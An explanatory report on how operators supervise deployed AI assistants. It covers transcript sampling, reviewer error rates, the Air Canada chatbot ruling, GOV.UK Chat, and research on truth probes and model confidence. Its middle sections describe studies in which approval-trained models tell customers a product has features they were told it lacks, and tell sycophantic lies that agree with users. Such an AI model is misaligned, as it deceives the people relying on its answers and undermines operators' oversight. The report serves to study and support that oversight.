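# Supervising deployed AI systems that cannot judge their own accuracy: transcript sampling, corrections and review capacity

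## What supervising a deployed language system involves

Organisations use language models, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude, to answer questions from the public, draft letters and take notes. The models make mistakes, and a model's stated confidence is weak evidence that its answer is right, so people have to find the mistakes themselves. Supervision means reading what the system produced in real use, deciding whether it was correct, and changing something when it was not. This is the duty of the operator, the organisation that deploys the system and is responsible for its output.

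In the small-claims case *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal applied that responsibility to a chatbot. Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares on 11 November 2022, the day Moffatt's grandmother died. The chatbot replied that a customer who had already travelled could still apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but it linked to a page saying that the airline gave no bereavement discount once travel was complete. Moffatt booked flights from Vancouver to Toronto and back at the ordinary price, applied for the reduction on 17 November, and exchanged emails with the airline into February. On 8 February 2023, after Moffatt had sent a screenshot, an Air Canada representative conceded that the chatbot had used "misleading words" and said the airline had noted the issue so it could update the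 chatbot. The two sides still could not agree on a refund.

Air Canada argued that it could not be liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called the argument "a remarkable submission". He held that the chatbot was part of the website and that the airline was responsible for everything on its website. The airline also pointed out that the correct policy was available on the linked page, but Rivers replied that it had not explained why customers should have to check one part of its site against another. He found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make sure its chatbot was accurate, and ordered it to pay $650.88 in damages plus interest and fees, for a total of $812.02.

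The ruling has a narrow legal reach because a Canadian small-claims tribunal does not bind American courts. According to a legal commentary on Mondaq, which makes that point, the case matters partly because ordinary principles of care and reliance were enough to decide it. Air Canada never disclosed how its chatbot worked, so it may not have been a language model. But the finding about reasonable care concerns supervision. The airline acknowledged the fault 89 days after the chatbot's reply, to a customer who had saved a screenshot and kept writing. The tribunal's reasons contain no count of other customers who got the same reply.

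### How an assistant produces an answer

GOV.UK Chat, which answers questions about British government services, is a useful example because its makers have published so much about it. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) record *GOV.UK Chat* covers the version being tested in autumn 2025, and the Government Digital Service's *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) adds detail about the engineering.

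The system first runs a simple pattern check on each question and rejects it if it contains a phone number, email address or card number. The language model then classifies the question (a greeting, a request for advice, something that published guidance can answer) and selects a response from a fixed set. Engineers call this tool calling, where the model's output names a function and ordinary software runs it.

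If guidance can answer the user's question, the software runs a search. The operator has split roughly 100,000 web pages into about 700,000 passages and converted each into a list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get similar numbers. The search returns the passages closest in meaning to the question. The model receives these passages, the question and a set of standing instructions, and writes an answer from them. A model then screens the draft for tone, quality and advice the assistant is not supposed to give. The user sees the answer only after this screening, with links to the source pages.

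The Government Digital Service uses a model from the AI company Anthropic and does not train it. An operator in this position can edit only the script, which consists of the standing instructions, rules, fixed wordings and reference texts that steer the system.

An error can enter at almost any point in this chain. The page may be out of date, the search may return the wrong passage, the model may add something that the passage does not contain, or an instruction may make the model leave out an important exception. A reviewer who sees only the question and answer can often tell that something is wrong, but seldom why. A useful transcript, the stored record of one real interaction, therefore has to include the request, the answer, the material the system consulted and any tools it used. GOV.UK Chat comes fairly close to this, since according to DSIT it keeps questions, answers and the details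 of individual model responses for 12 months.

Even a full transcript does not show what the person did next, or the circumstances they forgot to mention. Some failures also contain no false statement, so a reviewer who looks only for false sentences will miss them. The Mondaq commentary describes a bank customer who types "I dispute this transaction" and gets a polite, accurate reply, but the message never reaches the staff who handle disputes.

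### Checking first, sampling afterwards, waiting for complaints

An operator can check every output before it takes effect, read a sample afterwards, or wait for people to complain. Many operators do some of each, and each method finds different problems.

Caddy is an AI assistant for advisers at the charity Citizens Advice. According to SCVO's *Building Caddy* (2025), an adviser talks to a client and then asks Caddy a question, Caddy drafts a response from trusted sources, and a supervisor reviews the draft before the adviser gets it. *Caddy*, a case study from the UK government's Incubator for Artificial Intelligence and its Citizens Advice partners, reports that in early trials 80% of drafts were good enough to pass on without revision, and that drafting, checking and returning a message took about four minutes. In Money Advice Trust's *Harnessing AI to transform confirmation of advice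 letters*, the debt charity had advisers check more than 500 drafted letters. Over 45% needed no change, and a further 47% needed at most two or three minutes of editing.

This is the only arrangement of the three that can stop an error before it reaches anyone. It catches only the errors the supervisor recognises, and a draft with an overlooked error looks the same in the figures as a good one. A supervisor who passes four drafts in five untouched is also strongly tempted to skim the next one. Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* mentions a March 2026 paper on service workers who failed to validate AI-generated content, in which the researchers attributed this mainly to nobody paying attention to the errors. A four-minute wait suits an adviser with a client on the line better than a member of the public using a chatbot. GOV.UK Chat took 10.7 seconds on average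 in its pilots, and users wanted it faster.

By reading a sample of conversations afterwards, an operator can find errors that no user noticed and, if the sample is properly drawn, estimate how common they are. *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (Government Digital Service, 2026) reports that 10,136 people asked 23,838 questions in the web pilot, and that staff scored 1,084 question-and-answer pairs from 419 conversations by hand, covering under 5% of the questions. Using subject experts and automated tools together, the team reports a rise in accuracy from 76% at the earliest benchmark to 90% across the system's development. Sampling comes too late to help people who have already had a wrong answer, and it often misses rare faults. A fault that affects one conversation in a thousand will be absent from most samples of a hundred.

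Complaints take the least work to collect but are by far the most selective source. Users complain only if they notice that the answer was wrong, connect the harm to it, and think it is worth reporting. Moffatt did all three, helped by having a written refusal and several hundred dollars at stake. But if an assistant wrongly tells someone that they cannot claim a benefit, they do not apply, so no refusal or other later event reveals the mistake.

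Users also overrate their ability to notice errors. *How we're designing GOV.UK Chat* (Government Digital Service, 2024) reports that some research participants believed the answers could not be inaccurate because the information came from GOV.UK, and some believed they would spot any inaccuracy. Understanding improved after the designers rewrote the introductory warnings, with just under 80% of participants recognising that answers could contain mistakes. But a user who knows this may still not recognise a wrong answer. For the same reason, the links that GOV.UK Chat places under each answer mainly help users who already doubt it. The "human review" entry in DSIT's record describes only encouraging users to check those links, although the operator's staff also read conversation logs.

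Satisfaction surveys can also miss wrong answers, and the clearest evidence comes from a service staffed by people. For the Office of the Auditor General of Canada's *Canada Revenue Agency Contact Centres* (2025), auditors placed 167 test calls to the tax agency, asking questions to which they already knew the correct answers. Agents answered general questions about individual taxes accurately 17% of the time, and questions about benefits 56% of the time. Yet the agency reported that 77% of callers were satisfied. According to Daily Hive's *Canadians calling CRA face delays, often given wrong info, auditor general finds* (2025), that figure came from surveys of less than 2% of answered calls. Complaints about the service had risen by 145% since 2021–22, but callers also had more reason to complain about waiting times, and a rising total does not show which answers were wrong.

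They also put six questions to the agency's chatbot, Charlie, which had been answering the public since February 2020. It answered two accurately, according to iPhone in Canada's *Auditor General Slams Ottawa’s $18 Million CRA Chatbot ‘Charlie’* (2025). Six questions are far too few to estimate a rate, and Charlie follows fixed rules instead of generating text.

### A running example

The calculations that follow use an invented example. An advice service runs an assistant that handles 10,000 conversations a week about welfare benefits. The service does not know how often the assistant is wrong. A human reviewer needs 6 minutes to read each transcript and judge it against a reference. Reviewing every transcript would take 1,000 hours a week, so the service reviews a sample.

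The scale is plausible for a national service, though somewhat high. The Government Digital Service's *Answers in seconds, 24/7* (2026) reports that GOV.UK Chat received more than 15,000 questions in the seven weeks after its quiet release on 26 March 2026, and that benefits were among the topics most in demand.

The operator wants to know the error rate, meaning the share of all conversations in a period that contain at least one materially wrong answer. Counting by conversation gives a different figure from counting by answer. If 5% of answers are wrong and the errors are independent, a conversation with three answers has a 14% chance of containing at least one wrong answer (1 − 0.95³). The rate also depends on what counts as wrong. GOV.UK Chat's assessors call an answer accurate only if it meets every standard for published content, and many of the answers they called inaccurate dealt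 with only part of the question. Their 90% accuracy therefore does not translate into a 10% error rate in the sense used here.

Reviewers make mistakes too, of two kinds. Sensitivity is the share of truly wrong transcripts that a reviewer marks as wrong. Specificity is the share of truly correct transcripts that a reviewer marks as correct. Both terms apply equally to an automated grader, a program that judges transcripts in place of a reviewer or ahead of one. Suppose that the true error rate is 5%, that sensitivity is 80% and specificity 95%, and that the operator reads 400 transcripts, which takes 40 hours. On average the results look like this:

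| | Marked wrong | Marked correct | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truly wrong | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| Truly correct | 19 | 361 | 380 |
| Total | 35 | 365 | 400 |

The reviewers have marked 35 transcripts out of 400 as wrong, or 8.75%, when the truth is 5%. More than half of those 35 were fine. The general relation is

marked rate = (error rate × sensitivity) + (1 − error rate) × (1 − specificity)

When most transcripts are correct, wrongly marking even a small share of them as errors adds a lot to the total number marked. An operator who takes the marked error rate at face value will misjudge the assistant and spend time correcting answers that were right.

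The number of complaints is a poor guide to how often an assistant is wrong, because the operator doesn't know what share of affected users complain. Suppose ten people complain, with good reason, about wrong answers in a week of 10,000 conversations. The assistant could have been wrong in 100 conversations, with one affected user in ten complaining. It could equally have been wrong in 500, with one in fifty complaining, or in 2,000, with one in two hundred. The operator sees ten complaints in each case and cannot tell an error rate of 1% from one of 20% without reading transcripts.

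### The supervision loop

Supervision requires the operator to sample transcripts and act on the results. The operator draws a sample, judges it, finds the cause of each error, corrects the cause, tests the correction, and samples again, always in that order.

Suppose a reviewer finds that the benefits assistant told a part-time worker that any earnings rule out a carer's payment. The rule actually allows earnings up to a limit. The transcript shows that the search returned the right passage, including the limit. The error came from the script, where somebody had added an instruction to answer in one sentence, which left no room for the exception. If the transcript had included only the question and the answer, the operator might well have rewritten a reference text that was already correct.

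The correction is a change to that instruction. Because the instruction affects every topic, a fix for carers could damage answers about housing or pensions, so the operator has to test for that. It can run a replay test, which puts stored real questions through the system before and after the change and compares the answers. The Government Digital Service scores GOV.UK Chat on six criteria, including factual accuracy and completeness, and aims for each change to improve at least one without making another worse. It also rules out fixes aimed at particular questions, because the assistant has to cover all the government's published guidance.

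Correcting the script does not help the carers who have already received the wrong reply. The Mondaq commentary raises the question of whether an operator must identify the other users an error affected, which will depend on the applicable law. The operator can identify them only if it has kept the transcripts. If the benefits assistant's fault had run for 89 days, as long as Air Canada took to acknowledge its own, the operator would have about 127,000 conversations to search.

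The operator then draws a new sample from live traffic, because a replay test covers only questions that people have already asked, and the system changes between reviews. For example, GOV.UK Chat's search index updates whenever a department publishes or updates a page, so an answer that was right at the last review can be wrong at the next, even if no one has changed the assistant.

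## Whether language models have a concept of truth

People often explain a language model's mistakes by saying that it "has no concept of truth", which can mean three different things. It can mean that training does not reward truth as such, that nothing inside the trained model distinguishes true statements from false ones, or that the model does distinguish them internally but its answers do not reliably depend on that distinction. Each claim needs different evidence, and an operator can justify its review work without proving all three.

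### What training rewards

In the first stage of training, the model processes a huge body of text and, at each point, computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. Software then adjusts the model's internal numbers to raise the probability of the token that did come next. This minimises the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave that token. The formula has no term for whether the text is true. If one web page gives last year's earnings limit for a benefit and another gives this year's, training raises the probability of both.

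A model trained to predict text is still likely to state many truths, because people write them down so often. Models seldom get Einstein's birthday wrong, as Kalai, Nachum and colleagues observe in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025). Obscure facts are harder. The team asked an open model, DeepSeek-V3, for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different dates, all wrong.

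Kalai and colleagues show mathematically that such errors would appear even if every sentence in the training text were true. They compare two tasks: producing a valid statement, and sorting a half-and-half mixture of valid and invalid statements. Any model that can do the first can also do the second, since the probability it gives a statement can serve as the test. From this they derive a lower limit on errors:

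error rate when producing ≳ 2 × error rate when sorting

Birthdays follow no pattern, so knowing a thousand of them does not help with the next. For facts of this kind, the share that appears exactly once in the training text indicates how many the model has effectively never learned. If 20% of birthdays appear only once, a model that has had only prediction training should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. This limit comes from *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), an earlier paper by Kalai and Santosh Vempala. Some systems can avoid these errors, such as a program that looks up answers to a fixed list of questions and outputs "I don't know" for any other question.

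After training a model to predict text, developers usually train it on human approval. *The Polite Liar* (DeVilling, 2025) describes the three steps of this technique, called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers first train the model on examples of good answers. They then show people pairs of answers, ask which is better, and train a second model to predict those preferences. Finally, they adjust the original model so that the second model scores its answers highly.

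DeVilling goes too far in arguing that this makes a model indifferent to truth by construction, on the grounds that the score measures how satisfied people are. A rater who knows the earnings limit will mark down an answer that gets it wrong, so the score does reflect accuracy when the rater knows the facts. Kalai and colleagues cite evidence that training of this kind has reduced conspiracy theories and common misconceptions in models' answers. DeVilling's argument is stronger for questions the rater cannot check, where a confident and complete answer may well score higher than a hedged one. DeVilling's claims about what raters prefer rest on argument and other people's studies.

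Benchmarks, the standard sets of questions developers use to compare models, create a further incentive to guess. Most give one point for a correct answer and nothing for anything else. If a model's best guess has a 30% chance of being right, guessing earns 0.3 points on average and "I don't know" earns zero. Any guess with a chance of being right therefore scores higher on average than admitting ignorance, which is the central point in Kalai and colleagues' account of why errors persist. They examined ten widely used benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth gave partial credit, though its scoring guide might still rank an admission of ignorance below a fair answer containing a fabrication.

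Their proposed remedy is to state a confidence threshold t in each question and deduct t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. A guess with probability p of being right then has an expected score of

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

which is above zero only when p is greater than t. With a threshold of 90% the penalty is 9 points, and the 30% guess now loses 6 points on average.

The result about scores is a proof, but the claim that it affects deployed models rests on an inference about what developers aim for. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a shorter account of the research for general readers, acknowledges that evaluations do not directly cause the errors. The incentive to guess also applies to assistants that search before answering, because right-or-wrong scoring still rewards a guess when the search finds nothing useful.

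The claim that training does not reward truth is therefore only partly right. It holds for training on prediction, which rewards truth only as far as the text being predicted is true. Training on right-or-wrong tests does reward correct answers, but it does not reward a model for telling what it has good grounds for from what it is guessing. A benefits assistant needs to make that distinction when the guidance does not cover somebody's case.

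### Bullshit as indifference to truth

Much of this debate uses terms from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's 1986 essay *On Bullshit*, later published as a short book. Frankfurt distinguishes liars, who have to pay attention to the truth in order to hide it, from bullshitters, who don't care whether a statement is true, only whether it has the desired effect on the audience. A bullshitter can therefore say something true by accident and still be bullshitting.

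Several writers have applied the term "bullshit" to language models. In *Machine Bullshit*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) try to measure the models' indifference to truth. They borrow a distinction between "soft" bullshit, which is indifferent to truth, and "hard" bullshit, which also misleads the audience about the speaker's motives.

Their Bullshit Index compares two things for each of a set of statements. The first is p, the probability that the model assigns to the statement being true. To obtain it, the researchers put the matter to the model as a multiple-choice question and read off the probability of the first token of the reply. They call this the model's internal belief. The second is y, which is 1 if the model's answer to the user presents the statement as true and 0 if it presents it as false. The index is

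BI = 1 − |r|, with r = ((μ₁ − μ₀) / σ) × √(q(1 − q))

Here μ₁ is the average p of the statements the model presents as true, μ₀ is the average p of those it presents as false, σ is the standard deviation of p, and q is the share of statements it presents as true. The quantity r is the ordinary correlation between a number and a yes-or-no variable.

A model might assign probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.1 to four statements. If it tells users that the two likely statements are true and the two unlikely ones are false, r is 0.99 and the index is 0.01. If it instead presents the first and last as true and the other two as false, the average probability is 0.5 in both groups, so r is zero and the index is 1. A model that systematically lied would reverse every claim, so r would be close to −1 and the index would again be near zero. A low index therefore doesn't show that a model is honest.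 It also doesn't show that the model is accurate, because a model that faithfully reports mistaken probabilities also gets a low score.

Liang and colleagues tested the effect of approval training in a simulated shop. The model advised a customer who wanted a particular feature, and the researchers controlled what it had been told about the cheapest product: that the product had the feature, that it lacked it, or nothing either way. There were 3,600 scenarios. They compared two small open models, Llama-2-7b and Llama-3-8b, before and after training for immediate user satisfaction. The results for Llama-3-8b were:

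| What the model had been told | Claimed the feature was present, before | Claimed the feature was present, after |
|---|---|---|
| Feature present | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| No information | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| Feature absent | 11.8% | 67.9% |

The Bullshit Index rose by 0.285 on its scale of 0 to 1 (95% confidence interval 0.216 to 0.355). The multiple-choice probabilities did not worsen by a similar amount, so the researchers conclude that the training weakened the link between those probabilities and the answers, rather than making the model more confused about the facts. After training, over 80% of the answers received the top satisfaction rating, so satisfaction was a poor guide to accuracy, as it was among the Canadian tax agency's callers.

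This is good evidence that approval training *can* have such an effect, but much weaker evidence about any particular commercial assistant. The models were small, the training aimed at immediate satisfaction, and the setting encouraged pleasing answers. The paper also reports index values of 0.952 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.987 for GPT-4o, which are close to total indifference, but these deserve little weight. The correlation printed for GPT-4o-mini is −0.48, which would give an index of 0.52 under the paper's formula, though a misplaced decimal point would explain the difference. Even if that is the explanation, the test used only scenarios in which the relevant facts were unfavourable. If the model gives nearly all such statements a low probability, p hardly varies and the correlation can be low for that reason alone.

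### Objections to the term

Many philosophers think that a speaker makes a sincere assertion only if they believe what they say and intend to communicate it. In *Chatbot apologies*, Magnus, Buccella and D'Cruz (2025) describe the common argument that chatbots have neither beliefs nor intentions and so cannot assert anything. If that is right, it is odd to call a model indifferent to truth in the way Frankfurt's bullshitter is, just as it would be odd to call a thermometer indifferent to the weather. Carl Bergstrom and Brandon Ogbunu avoid this difficulty by attributing the bullshit to the intentions of the model's designers. Liang and colleagues reject that approach and speak of the model's "effective" beliefs and intentions, which they infer from its behavior.

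The premise about belief is disputed. Iwan Williams and Tim Bayne hold that the models behind advanced chatbots probably have representations that are "at least somewhat belief-like". Magnus and colleagues are more doubtful, but for the sake of argument they accept Fintan Mallory's proposal that users treat a chatbot's output as an assertion in a kind of make-believe. Somebody can use Orion's belt to find their way around the night sky without thinking there is a hunter up there. Likewise, a user can take a chatbot's sentence as a claim about housing benefit and check it against the rules, whatever they think about the chatbot's mind.

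The sentence "you cannot apply" is right or wrong about the rules whether or not anyone asserted it, and that is enough for an operator to check it. Calling the output "bullshit" compares it to a human vice, which may mislead people into looking for a motive.

A more practical objection is that the "internal belief" in the Bullshit Index is still a kind of answer, since it is the probability of a reply to a multiple-choice question. A high index shows that two ways of questioning the model give conflicting results. To find out whether the model represents truth at all, researchers have to look at the computation that comes before the answer.

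### Looking for truth inside the model

A model processes text in successive layers, and each layer produces a long list of numbers for every token. Researchers call these numbers activations. Llama-3.1-8B, for example, has 32 layers and lists of 4,096 numbers. A linear probe is a simple program that tries to predict from one such list whether a statement is true. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, build theirs as follows:

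1. They collect statements with known answers, such as "The city of Paris is in France", half of them true and half false.
2. They run each statement through the model and record the activations at the final full stop in one chosen layer. By that point the model has processed the whole sentence.
3. They subtract the average of all the recorded lists, which leaves the ways in which each statement differs from the rest.
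4. They give each of the 4,096 numbers a weight, multiply, add up the results and convert the total into a probability between 0 and 1. A fitting procedure adjusts the weights until true statements tend to get high probabilities and false ones low probabilities.
5. They test the finished probe on statements that it has not seen.

The weights define a line through the space of activations, and researchers call it a truth direction. The probe computes σ(w · h), where h is the adjusted list of activations, w is the weights, and σ is the function that turns the weighted sum into a probability.

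The usual measure of a probe's success is AUROC, the chance that it gives a randomly chosen true statement a higher score than a randomly chosen false one. An AUROC of 1 is perfect, and 0.5 is no better than guessing. An AUROC near zero means that the probe separates the statements well but scores the false ones higher.

*The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (Vicidomini, 2026) compares pairs such as "The Sun is a star" and "The Sun is a planet", and takes its measurements at the full stop. A measurement at the last word could reflect only the difference between the words "star" and "planet". The full stop is the same in both sentences, so any difference there comes from what the model has computed from the preceding words.

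Probes are very good at separating simple true statements from false ones. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, built sets of definitional, empirical, logical, fictional and ethical statements and used them to test probes, mainly on Llama-3.3-70B. Probes scored above 0.95 on the kind of statement used to fit them, and a probe fitted on any one kind generally worked on the others. For example, the weights that separate "A triangle has three sides" from its false counterpart also help to separate true statements about Frodo from false ones. These results are hard to reconcile with the claim that nothing inside the model distinguishes truth from falsehood.

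The same probes, fitted on the ordinary statements, failed on two kinds of lying, scoring about 0.55 on both. To create sycophantic lies, where a model changes its answer to suit the user, Ying and colleagues asked science and mathematics questions twice, the second time adding a biography in which the user claimed expertise and named a preferred answer. They kept cases where the model switched to that answer and matched them with cases where it did not. For "expectation-inverted" lying, they told the model to pretend to be dishonest, so that a true statement broke the user's expectation and counted as the lie.

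The second failure is partly a matter of definition, since a probe that tracks literal truth should struggle when the researchers count a true sentence as a lie. The failure on sycophancy is more worrying for using probes as lie detectors, because agreeing with a mistaken user is a realistic fault. A single probe fitted on all the collections together performed well again, so a shared direction does exist. But Ying and colleagues warn that a probe fitted on a broad range of examples may still miss new kinds of deception.

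Poulis and colleagues varied the difficulty of the statements instead, using four models with between 2 and 9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets). Their probes were reliable on statements that required recalling a fact, denying one or combining two. They got much worse when the model had to keep track of intermediate results, as in "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by five names. A probe fitted on lists of two cities scored only 0.57 on lists of five, and even one fitted on lists of five scored only 0.82. In arithmetic, probes worked on statements with one operation but deteriorated quickly with two or three.

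Results also depend on which layer is probed. In early layers, a probe fitted on plain statements scored close to zero on their negated versions, apparently because it had picked up a feature of sentence form instead of truth. Probes on the middle layers did not have this problem. Vicidomini found a similar reversal in a small model, with scores of 0.981 on affirmative statements and 0.079 on negated ones. Poulis and colleagues also recovered a different direction when the question "Is the following correct?" came before a statement.

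These limits leave room for disagreement about what probes detect. A probe finds whatever in the activations correlates with the labels, which might be truth or might be how familiar a statement is from the training text. Success with fictional and logical statements makes a crude familiarity explanation less plausible but doesn't rule it out. Failure is also ambiguous. A model could store truth in a form that a weighted sum cannot detect, and Poulis and colleagues acknowledge that longer sentences may account for some of the decline they found.

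These failures matter for a benefits service because deciding whether a claimant qualifies often means combining several conditions and comparing a total with a limit, which is closer to the counting and arithmetic tasks than to recalling where Paris is. The results also depend on what the model knows. In Vicidomini's tests, a single truth direction scored 0.938 on common facts that the model could reproduce, but 0.792 on a collection of which the model could reproduce only about a third. An operator using a commercial model over the internet usually can't use this method, because it requires access to the model's activations.

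### Whether the answers depend on it

Even if a model can internally separate many true statements from false ones, it can still give wrong answers. Sometimes the internal signal is weak or mistaken, and sometimes the signal is correct but the model's answer does not match it.

The shop experiment is the clearest example of a model's answers not matching the information available to it. After approval training, when the model had been told that the feature was absent, it still claimed in 67.9% of cases that the feature was present. The association between the information and the claim, measured by Cramér's V (which runs from 0 to 1), fell from 0.575 to 0.269. The answers still depended on the facts to some extent, but much less than a customer would need.

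The work on sycophancy supports the same conclusion, though less firmly. Ying and colleagues treat the answer a model gives without seeing the user's biography as its true belief, and a later switch towards the user's answer as a lie. But deferring to somebody who claims a doctorate in mathematics can be sensible, and the original answer may have been wrong. Their comparison of models before and after the later stages of training gives better evidence. Probes fitted on other kinds of truth scored 0.74 on sycophantic lying in the earlier versions of Llama's 8- and 70-billion-parameter models, but only 0.59 and 0.62 in the chat versions. Later training moved the internal pattern for sycophantic lying further from the other patterns for truth.

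They also intervened on Llama-8B by adding a truth direction to its activations while it processed 1,024 factual questions. If answers depended on a general sense of truth, adding the shared direction should have favoured correct answers, but it slightly favoured incorrect ones. Most directions fitted on a single kind of statement did help, but the effects were small and almost absent where the model had initially preferred the wrong answer. A probe can therefore accurately detect something that has little influence on what the model writes.

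The last of the three claims has the best support. Models carry usable internal information about truth, at least for simple facts, but their answers do not reliably follow it. Most of the evidence comes from open models of modest size, and how closely answers follow this information surely varies between models and questions. The claim that models contain no representation of truth is wrong for the models that researchers have probed. The claim about training is true of the prediction stage but only partly true of later stages.

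Practical supervision depends only on the claim about answers. Even if training rewarded truth perfectly, the operator would still have to check whether it had worked. Users see only a model's answers, however good its internal sense of truth may be. An instruction in the script can also spoil an answer, as in the carer's payment example.

Even if answers faithfully followed the model's internal signal, they could still be wrong, because that signal reflects the text the model has processed and a benefit rule can change overnight. A model that gave last year's limit, in line with its internal signal, would score well on the Bullshit Index and still cost a claimant money. The reviewer therefore has to compare each answer with the rule in force that day. Asking the model whether it is sure cannot replace this check, because its reply is also shaped by training that can reward sounding certain.

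## Why a model's confidence and self-checks are weak evidence of accuracy

An operator who cannot read every transcript can ask the model how confident it is, ask it to check its answer for mistakes, or ask the same question several times and compare the replies. Each method catches some errors. But the model can give many wrong answers with high confidence, miss the mistakes when it checks them, and repeat the same answers when asked again, so none of these methods shows which transcripts are safe to leave unread.

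### Calibration and discrimination

A model is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy: of the answers it gives with 80% confidence, 80% are right. It discriminates if right answers tend to get higher confidence than wrong ones. Cacioli (2026), in *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, keeps these two properties apart, and a model can have either without the other. Suppose two invented assistants each answer 100 questions and get 80 right:

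| Assistant | Stated confidence | Answers | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 100 | 80 | 20 |
| B | 99% | 80 | 80 | 0 |
| B | 85% | 20 | 0 | 20 |

Assistant A is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help an operator find the 20 wrong answers. Assistant B is badly calibrated, since every answer it gives with 85% confidence is wrong, but an operator who had noticed this pattern could find all 20 errors by reading only those answers.

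The usual measure of calibration is expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers sort the answers into groups by confidence, take the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, weighting each by the group's size:

ECE = Σ (answers in group / all answers) × |accuracy − average confidence|

Assistant A scores 0, and assistant B scores 0.8 × 0.01 + 0.2 × 0.85, or about 0.18. Researchers measure discrimination with AUROC, which is also used for truth probes. Here it compares an assistant's confidence in its right answers with its confidence in its wrong ones. With ties counted as half, assistant A scores 0.5 and assistant B scores 1.

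Real models can resemble assistant A. In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, Lee (2026) gave six models three handwritten exam answers about happiness and asked them to match each one to its writer: a boy of 17, a woman of 28 or a man of 45. In the plain version of the task, GPT-5.6 Sol was right 63% of the time, with an average confidence of 64%. But across four versions of the task, the correlation between its confidence and its correctness was −0.015, effectively zero. Only Claude Fable 5 had a significant positive correlation, a weak +0.12. Gemini 3.1 Pro (−0.14), Grok 4.5 (−0.21) and GPT-4o (−0.27) tended to be more confident when they were wrong, so an operator who sent only their low-confidence answers for review would have sent the ones more likely to be right.

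Lee used only three texts, and chose them because the youngest writer sounded the oldest, so these figures are weak evidence about ordinary questions. A broader test gave a milder result. In *Before You Interpret the Profile* (2026), Cacioli gave 20 models 524 questions and tasks, and after nearly every answer asked the model whether to keep or withdraw it. In 16 of the models, the choice correlated only weakly with correctness, at 0.18 on average. The other four showed no useful relationship. Gemini 3.1 Pro's correlation was almost zero, while DeepSeek-R1's was −0.80, meaning that it mostly withdrew right answers and kept wrong ones. Cacioli recommends testing whether a model's self-reports follow correctness before relying on them, which an operator can do only with answers that somebody has already judged.

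### What inflates stated confidence

Part of the excess confidence comes from training. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) compared six open models before and after instruction tuning, the later training that turns a text predictor into a chat assistant. It tested them on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects, and took the probability of each option as the model's confidence. Instruction tuning raised accuracy by 3.7 percentage points on average, but it raised calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy, by 13.1 points. Putting the questions in chat format added another 2.7 points to the calibration error.

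They then tested whether the model's confidence in an answer depends on who appears to have given it. The researchers put each of the four options into a chat transcript, once as the user's answer and once as the assistant's, and asked the model how likely that answer was to be right. Average confidence was higher when the answer appeared as the assistant's. The difference was 16 points when they measured the probability the model assigned to the word "true", 18 when they asked for a percentage, and 27 when the model chose a label from "very low" to "very high". Most of this extra confidence went to wrong answers, because three of the four options are wrong in every question.

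The effect varied widely. For confidence ratings given as percentages, it was 1.5 points in Llama 3.1 70B and 35 points in Qwen3 30B. The researchers call it an ownership bias, although they had placed the answers in the assistant's turn themselves and the model would not have chosen most of them. Their remedy, which any operator can try, is to present the model's answer as the user's when asking for a confidence rating. This lowers inflated ratings and so improves calibration. But if the ratings of right and wrong answers fall by the same amount, the operator still can't tell them apart any better.

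In *Wired for Overconfidence*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) looked for the parts of a model that produce inflated confidence ratings. They worked mainly with two small models of about 3 billion parameters each and three sets of factual questions. The model answered a question, then rated its confidence from 0 to 99. When the answer was wrong, the researchers replaced it in the transcript with the correct one, changed nothing else, and compared the model's internal activity in the two versions. In some cases, the model's preference for a high rating fell sharply when they inserted the correct answer. They used these cases to trace the components responsible, and found most of them in the middle and later layers.

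Cutting the 3,000 most important connections, fewer than 0.6% of the total, removed 74% to 79% of the models' preference for high ratings over low ones. Damping ten components also improved calibration across a whole question set, including questions not used in the search. With the best settings tried, the calibration error on one set fell from 0.492 to 0.111 in Qwen2.5-3B and from 0.570 to 0.018 in Llama-3.2-3B.

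This is good evidence that specific components can raise confidence in wrong answers, at least in small models. It is weaker evidence that the same components act regardless of whether the answer is right, because the researchers searched only among wrong answers. Assistant A also achieves a low calibration error by stating the same confidence level every time. Damping components, like probing for truth, requires access to the model's internals.

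### When there is no right answer to give

Even good calibration may hold only for the kind of question on which somebody measured it. Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues (2026), in *When Confidence Fails*, gave five models 500 multiple-choice questions from Indian medical entrance exams. They then removed the correct option from each question and replaced it with "Insufficient information to determine the correct answer". The results for four of the models were:

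| Model | Accuracy, original questions | Average confidence, original questions | Chose "insufficient information" after removal | Average confidence after removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 83% | 81% | 19% | 69% |
| GPT-4o | 78% | 91% | 38% | 86% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 71% | 90% | 37% | 87% |
| Mistral-7B | 50% | 99% | 24% | nearly 100% |

GPT-5 was well calibrated on the original questions. When the correct option was removed, it still chose a wrong option in 81% of cases, and its average confidence fell by only 12 points. The paper's figures for its fifth model, LLaMA-3-8B, are inconsistent, because the paper reports high-confidence wrong answers in 82.8% of cases but wrong answers overall in only 79.8%.

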